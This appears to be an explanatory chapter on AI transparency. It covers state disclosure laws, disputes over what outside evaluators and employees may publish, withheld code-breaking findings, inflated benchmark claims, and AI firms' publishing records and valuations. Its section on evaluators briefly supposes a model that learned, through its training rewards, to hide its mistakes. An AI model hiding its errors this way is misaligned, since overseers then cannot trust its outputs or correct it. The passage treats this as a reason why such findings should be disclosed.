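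A company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes under SB 53, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than removing material without notice, because readers know what to ask about. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

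SB 53 also applies to withheld models. A developer has to publish a report once it lets anyone outside the company use a model, even if it chooses those users carefully. If only its own staff use the model, officials get a summary of the risks but the public gets no report.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a state office to oversee the developers. None of the three laws requires a company to publish its model's size or training method. The main change for companies that already wrote detailed system cards is that they must now disclose some of what they used to volunteer. The federal testing framework remained voluntary and unpublished.

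### What outside evaluators may publish

Independent evaluators who have seen a company's tests could report on them to the public, which can't see them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". That month Anthropic also named Faculty, a firm owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, which means that Faculty's staff work inside Anthropic.

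Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

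On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, the two people said, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) also reports the companies' responses. Anthropic said the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could disclose when the cuts were large.

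Anthropic's exception covers the firms that most need independence, because a new evaluator has no reputation for standing up to the company. OpenAI's rule is better in that respect, but a small redaction can matter more than a large one. For example, an evaluator might find that a model learned to hide its mistakes because of how the company rewarded it in training. The reward method would be a trade secret, but other developers would need to know about it to avoid the same problem. Removing one sentence would protect the secret but leave the finding without its explanation. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap between trade secrets and findings does lead to arguments and redactions.

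Some evaluators may have stronger terms. According to Stan, one contract that Reuters saw stated that the laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. But even a firm with that right may hesitate to use it if the company decides who gets the next contract. A neutral board like the one researchers proposed in 2021 for choosing early testers would help with this.

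### What employees may say

Employees know more than any evaluator, and some of their contracts forbid them to criticise the company. In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported on a dispute over such a clause at DeepMind in London (summarised in Wilkins 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced*). DeepMind had already made it harder for its researchers to publish papers. Many employees had to sign the clause to get the job. Dozens joined a discussion group about it, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

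One employee argued that the technology was changing fast, that the public deserved to know about its harms, and that people often heard about those harms only when staff spoke out. Another said that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Wilkins gives no response from Google, and it isn't clear that the company would ever take an employee to court.

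British law protects employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as crimes and dangers to health and safety, whatever their contracts say. But it is less clear whether the law covers much of what a researcher might want to tell the public. If she thought that managers had rushed a safety test or exaggerated a result, she would have to guess whether a court would protect her. A clause that Google never enforces could still keep her quiet, because a wrong guess could be expensive and she can avoid that risk by saying nothing.

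In May 2024, journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. The public embarrassment led OpenAI to apologise and release former staff from most of these promises.

### The government and the code-breaking research

In December 2026 it emerged that the American government, like the companies in these disputes, had been pressing for restraint. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, advised organisations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

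Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that explained part of the urgency. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Much of this cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, for example, but may need longer than the age of the universe to recover them from the answer. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The weaknesses did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

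The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and had restricted access to the findings. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule.

This is one of the better cases for withholding a result. The method would help attackers at once, while defenders can start replacing the old encryption without knowing how it fails. But the statement does little to help defenders decide what to replace first, because it doesn't identify the weak systems. Rival code-breakers also learn from it that there is something to find. And outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. If the companies had a complete break, they could prove it without revealing the method, by decrypting a message that an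 outside cryptographer had prepared. A partial weakness is harder to demonstrate this way.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics of code-breaking. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused.

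VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, but considered the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. These judgements are compatible, because officials may have good reason to hide a method of breaking codes, but it is harder to justify hiding that they can hold back a model, or why they do so. Outsiders now have to wonder whether a company that delays a model is worried about safety, protecting its business or following an official request.

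A pause would also have a drawback. Spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once somebody finds a way to break the encryption, so learning of a weakness a year late puts another year of messages at risk. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing models for these abilities before release, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies did not mention a request to pause.

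On 8 December, the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei had attributed that request to the administration, so he and the NSA could both be right if another part of the government made it.

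## How claims of progress are tested, and what investors accept instead, 2024 to 2026

Companies that keep a model's design secret usually still publish its test scores, because good scores attract customers and investors. A sceptic who doesn't know how the model works can still ask who ran the test and who paid for it, whether the developer could have trained on the questions, how many attempts and how much computing the system used, and whether the tested system is the one that people can buy or download. In four well-known cases from 2024 and 2025, the first result looked less impressive once people learned some of these details.

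| System and test | First result | Later result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B, mathematics problems | 79.7% | 70.8% | Its makers corrected their scoring code |
| OpenAI's o3, research-level mathematics | Just over 25% | About 10% | An outside group tested the released model |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, chat leaderboard | 2nd | About 32nd | The leaderboard added the released model |
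| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, grid puzzles | 40.3% | 32% | An outside group used hidden puzzles |

### Reflection 70B and the faulty answer key

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI writing company, announced Reflection 70B and called it the best open-source model in the world. He had further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on data from the start-up Glaive so that it would correct its own mistakes as it answered. He reported that it beat GPT-4o on several standard tests.

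Shumer reported a suspiciously high score of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Hugh Zhang, who had criticised OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, pointed out that more than 1% of the test's official answers were probably wrong. A model that solved every problem correctly should therefore have scored less than 99%.

The testing company Artificial Analysis then ran the weights Shumer had published and found that they did worse than Llama 3.1 itself. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload, and gave testers access to a version on a private server. This version scored better, but the testers couldn't see what the server was running, and some users who asked it questions concluded that it was really Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself.

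In October Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published the weights, data and testing code, and denied having used Claude. When he reran the tests, the model scored 95.2% on GSM8K and 70.8% on the harder problems, where Shumer had announced 79.7%. Chaudhary blamed a bug in the original scoring code, which is plausible because people check their code less carefully when it gives them the result they hoped for. Outsiders noticed the problem within days only because Shumer had released weights. They would have had much less evidence if he had offered only the private server.

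### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, its newest reasoning model, had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test Epoch AI had built from new problems that can take specialists hours or days. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch's contract had stopped it from saying so earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

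OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get.

The company's access to the answers is more worrying than its payment for the problems. Hundreds of research-level problems are expensive to write, and a company has a reason to pay for a hard test if it wants to know how good its model is. But with the answers, even if nobody trains on them, researchers can try several versions of a model on the problems and keep the one that does best, which makes its score a little too high. A tester can look for this by comparing results on two equally hard sets of problems. If a model solves 40% of the problems whose answers the company has and 20% of the others, the 20% is the better estimate of its ability.

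When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had led with in December. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing, better software around the model, or a different selection of problems, since Epoch had used 290 problems and an older set had 180. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure close to Epoch's, so the company had disclosed the kind of result that customers could expect.

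### A thousand attempts at each puzzle

The non-profit ARC Prize tests how well systems handle unfamiliar rules. Each puzzle in its first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a hidden set of ARC Prize's puzzles when it made 6 attempts at each one before choosing its answer. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computing, it solved 87.5%. ARC Prize first estimated that the smaller run cost about $20 a puzzle, which implies roughly $3,400 a puzzle for the larger run. It later thought the larger run might have cost closer to $30,000 a puzzle. Four months after the test, OpenAI released a different version of o3 that used less computing and scored 53% at its medium setting.

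Extra attempts help even more if a test counts a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20). The higher figure may be relevant to a programmer, who can run all 20 programs and keep one that works, but it is nearly useless to a patient who gets 20 different diagnoses.

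In June 2025, Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters, could solve 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. Sapient credited a brain-inspired design in which one part of the model plans slowly while another works out the details quickly. The model scored 32% when ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize still considered impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2%.

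ARC Prize then investigated why the model worked, in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). An ordinary network of about the same size, without the two speeds, scored within about 5 points of it. Repeatedly revising the answer, a feature Sapient had said less about, had a much larger effect, and the first revision alone added 13 points. The model had also trained on the example grids from the puzzles it would later face, though not on their answers. When ARC Prize trained it only on those grids, it still solved 31% of the public puzzles. Because Sapient had published the code, ARC Prize could establish that the score was roughly right but that Sapient's explanation for it was mostly wrong.

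### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta disclosed in small print that it had entered an "experimental chat version". The downloadable weights were for a different version, which ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it.

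LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons to show what voters had preferred. The experimental version gave long, cheerful answers with plenty of emojis. Visitors may have sincerely liked these answers, but their votes were weak evidence about the model Meta was giving away. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as expected, and changed the rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. Testing many versions and announcing only the best score overstates how good that version is, even if every vote is honest. If all 27 were equally good and chance moved their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta's, and LMArena disputed parts of their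 analysis, but choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result regardless.

### Two claims about Erdős's problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, keeps a website that lists their status. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site lists a problem as open when he doesn't personally know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched old papers and found solutions that other people had published. Weil deleted the post, and a colleague at OpenAI withdrew a similar claim.

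The search was useful to Bloom, who could update his list. But OpenAI's staff had confused finding an answer with working one out. They could have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom or reading the papers GPT-5 had cited.

OpenAI's next famous claim about an Erdős problem was correct. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing it into a diamond with sides and shorter diagonal all one unit long gives five. Erdős conjectured that with very many points, the number of pairs can't grow much faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

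The nine mathematicians did not need access to the model to check the proof. Each step of a proof must follow from earlier steps or known results, so a reader with the right training can check it line by line. If every step is valid, the conclusion is true, regardless of whether OpenAI paid the checkers, how many attempts the model needed, or which geometry papers it had read. Anyone who distrusts the mathematicians can check the proof again. By contrast, an outsider who sees only a test score has to trust whoever calculated it.

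A correct proof may not be new, as Weil discovered, so somebody also has to search the literature. Checking takes experts' time, which is a growing problem now that AI can write papers faster than they can read them. Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report on a dispute among mathematicians over OpenAI, also mentioned concern about AI-written papers with false references and altered data. Proof-checking software can help with the reading, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the company's claim.

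The unit distance proof is excellent evidence that the conjecture is false and that an AI system can sometimes do original mathematics, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the system does it or what else it can do. The result is much more impressive if OpenAI gave the model only this problem than if it gave the model a thousand and published the only success. As with AlphaEvolve's multiplication method, readers can't tell which happened or how much the researchers helped. The public also couldn't use the internal model when the proof appeared.

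### Equal scores and unequal work

Most jobs don't produce anything as easy to check as a proof. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research and had its staff grade the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models roughly tied on Epoch's index of test results.

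Averages hide differences between tasks, but the gap is also to be expected because test designers prefer questions that a computer can mark, and companies can train their models on similar questions. Epoch's tasks also required judgement. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so a company that lets a model grade its own output may get an inflated score.

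Epoch did not build any of the models, and it knew what good work on these tasks looked like. But the tasks and graders all came from one organisation, and a business that mostly needs software might rank the models differently. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to the first GPT-6 Astra and tried it on every practical task it could think of, using more than 20 billion tokens. It called the model one of a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. A careful customer would test both models on their own work, including a few tasks they have never put online.

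### Claims to have reached AGI

On 8 December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo start-up led by former Google researcher Jad Tarifi, announced that it had successfully tested "the world's first AGI-capable model". Its three criteria were that the model learn new skills in unfamiliar areas without existing data or human help, learn them safely, and use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. Integral said robots had met these criteria by teaching themselves new tasks.

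The criteria are at least specific enough to test. An adult uses about 100 watts, so ten hours of practice at folding towels takes about 1 kilowatt-hour. An AI chip that draws 700 watts would use that much in less than an hour and a half. An outside tester could choose a task on the morning of the test and meter the energy used by the robot and its computers. The tester would first have to decide whether to count the energy a person used while growing up, or the energy Integral used for earlier training, since either would make a huge difference.

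Integral ran its own test and offered no scores that outsiders could compare with anyone else's. It did not say how many skills the robots had failed to learn. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment, and the public could not try the model. Hardly anyone had a good reason to believe the claim, though none of this shows that it was false. A small company that could do what Integral claimed would gain a lot from one public demonstration with tasks chosen by a sceptic.

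OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" in September 2026 was easier to examine because it came with a product that people could use. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) quoted Greg Brockman calling GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest level and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

Some of the questions about o3's figures also apply to these two. OpenAI had paid for the original FrontierMath problems, and the ARC-AGI-3 score depended on an adapter that kept the model's reasoning between requests. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, argued that the adapter was fair if OpenAI's products normally work that way. But OpenAI's chart compared the result with older models' scores, which were achieved without such an adapter. MindStudio also reported that ARC Prize considered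 the score a real advance in interactive reasoning, but not proof of general intelligence.

The same launch page included less impressive results. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its previous model. That is a large improvement, but the model still couldn't do a lot of ordinary office work. Two months after the launch, a newer version fell short of Epoch's standard for employees on every task. Epoch's tasks are a tiny part of the economy, but they are closer to the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI than coloured grids are.

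### Companies that publish no papers

Test scores are public claims, but many valuable AI companies publish no research that other scientists could examine. In July 2026 John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues posted a preprint on bioRxiv covering all 317 AI companies that had been privately held and worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author worked at the company, which usually means that the company led the work.

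The Chinese science news site ScienceNet reported that more than half of the companies had never led a paper. The rest had led 2,077, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. The top 5%, or about 16 companies, received over 90% of all citations, and OpenAI received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had led five or more papers.

Ioannidis asked how anyone could otherwise know that the companies' claims were true and repeatable. In 2015 he had questioned Theranos, a blood-testing company later found to be a fraud, because it had published no peer-reviewed research. An earlier study he led looked at 47 highly valued health start-ups. Healthcare Dive reported that 10 of the 18 still private had no highly cited medical papers. But he told MedCity News that publications could lag behind a company's valuation for legitimate reasons.

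Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face objected that AI companies work too fast for journals and often publish blog posts, technical reports, code and data instead. The study didn't count these. Ghosh thought it mattered little whether a result appeared in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company released enough code, data or weights for others to verify and build on it.

Paper counts are a weak measure of openness. A company that releases its weights with a good blog post gives a sceptic far more to check than one that publishes a paper with no code. Counting papers can also overstate openness, since a preprint may leave out nearly everything that matters. Ioannidis's figures are better evidence of how little most of these companies contribute to the scientific literature. For some of them, that is not a failing. A firm that uses someone else's model to sort invoices may have no scientific discovery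 to report, and its customers can see whether the invoices are sorted correctly.

AI companies have little financial reason to publish their discoveries. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer became a warning to the industry. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid the company for them, according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta.

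### What investors in Safe Superintelligence saw

Ilya Sutskever, who had argued for growing secrecy at OpenAI, left the company in May 2024. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which says it will make only one product, a safe superintelligence. According to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, SSI published no research in its first two years, and for a long time its website had little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

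Investors still raised SSI's valuation from $5 billion in September 2024, when it raised $1 billion, to $32 billion in 2025, when it raised another $2 billion. Outsiders can't be sure how much it has raised in total. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites a PitchBook figure of $7 billion before SSI's latest deal. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni gives $3 billion, which matches the two rounds that became public.

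Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* lists twelve AI laboratories, including SSI, that were together worth about $127 billion and had no product generally on sale. He thinks investors were "pricing CVs, not products". Nearly all the founders came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford. Sutskever's record is exceptional even in this group. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, and later worked on the GPT models.

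Sutskever's record is real evidence, because other people have tested the work. But SSI is attempting something new, and his earlier successes came with different colleagues, at laboratories that published much of their work. Two other companies on Etzioni's list have since released models. One was Reflection AI. Its founders included former DeepMind researchers, but its first model, Beam, did poorly against other open-weight models.

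A high valuation may mean only that investors think success is possible and would be enormously profitable, even if they consider it unlikely. A 4% chance of owning a company worth $1 trillion is worth $40 billion on average, so investors who gave SSI those odds could consider $32 billion a good price even while thinking they would probably lose their money. Charitable funders had reasoned similarly when they supported MIRI's unpublished research, though they hoped to benefit humanity rather than make a profit.

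Etzioni compares these laboratories to young biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research before they have anything to sell. Fewer than 10% of drugs at the pre-clinical stage reach the market. Yet a study of 319 biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016 found that together they created more than $100 billion in value, although over half failed. He argues that biotechnology investors pay in stages as a company reaches particular scientific results, whereas investors in these AI laboratories hand over one large sum because of who the founders are.

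SSI's next deal looked a little more like the biotechnology model. On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI after "obtaining rare access" to its closely guarded research. Seetharaman (2026) reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* that the deal had come together within weeks. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, SSI said that the investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year and that its research was now "worth scaling".

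NVIDIA had seen something that the public had not, and its willingness to invest $5 billion is some evidence that SSI's idea is good. But it did not say what it had seen, who had assessed it, or whether they had run their own tests. NVIDIA also sells the chips that SSI needs. If SSI spent $4 billion of the investment on NVIDIA's systems, and half of that was profit, NVIDIA would have only $3 billion at risk and would still own its shares. Investors with nothing to sell to SSI would need more confidence to pay the same price. NVIDIA had invested in nine of the twelve laboratories on Etzioni's list, so its support does little to distinguish SSI from the others.

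机器之心 reported that Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that the company planned to release its first model that month. Late in the month Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just got access to an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year. Many people assumed he meant SSI's. Both men would profit if others believed them. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

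Globes also described the rumoured breakthrough, an SSI model that could supposedly update its weights while reading a document, without losing earlier knowledge or its safety training. Most models' weights stay fixed after training, and the models lose what they have read when a conversation ends.

A tester with API access could give such a model a new textbook on Monday and set it an exam in a fresh conversation on Friday. A good score would not be enough to show that the model had learned the material, because ordinary software can save notes from the first conversation and add them to the second. To rule that out, she would need to run the model on her own computer with no stored notes, and compare its weights from before and after it read the textbook. She should also repeat an old exam and the safety tests to check whether the reading had damaged anything. SSI appears to have released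 no model by early December 2026, so the public can't yet run even the first of these tests.
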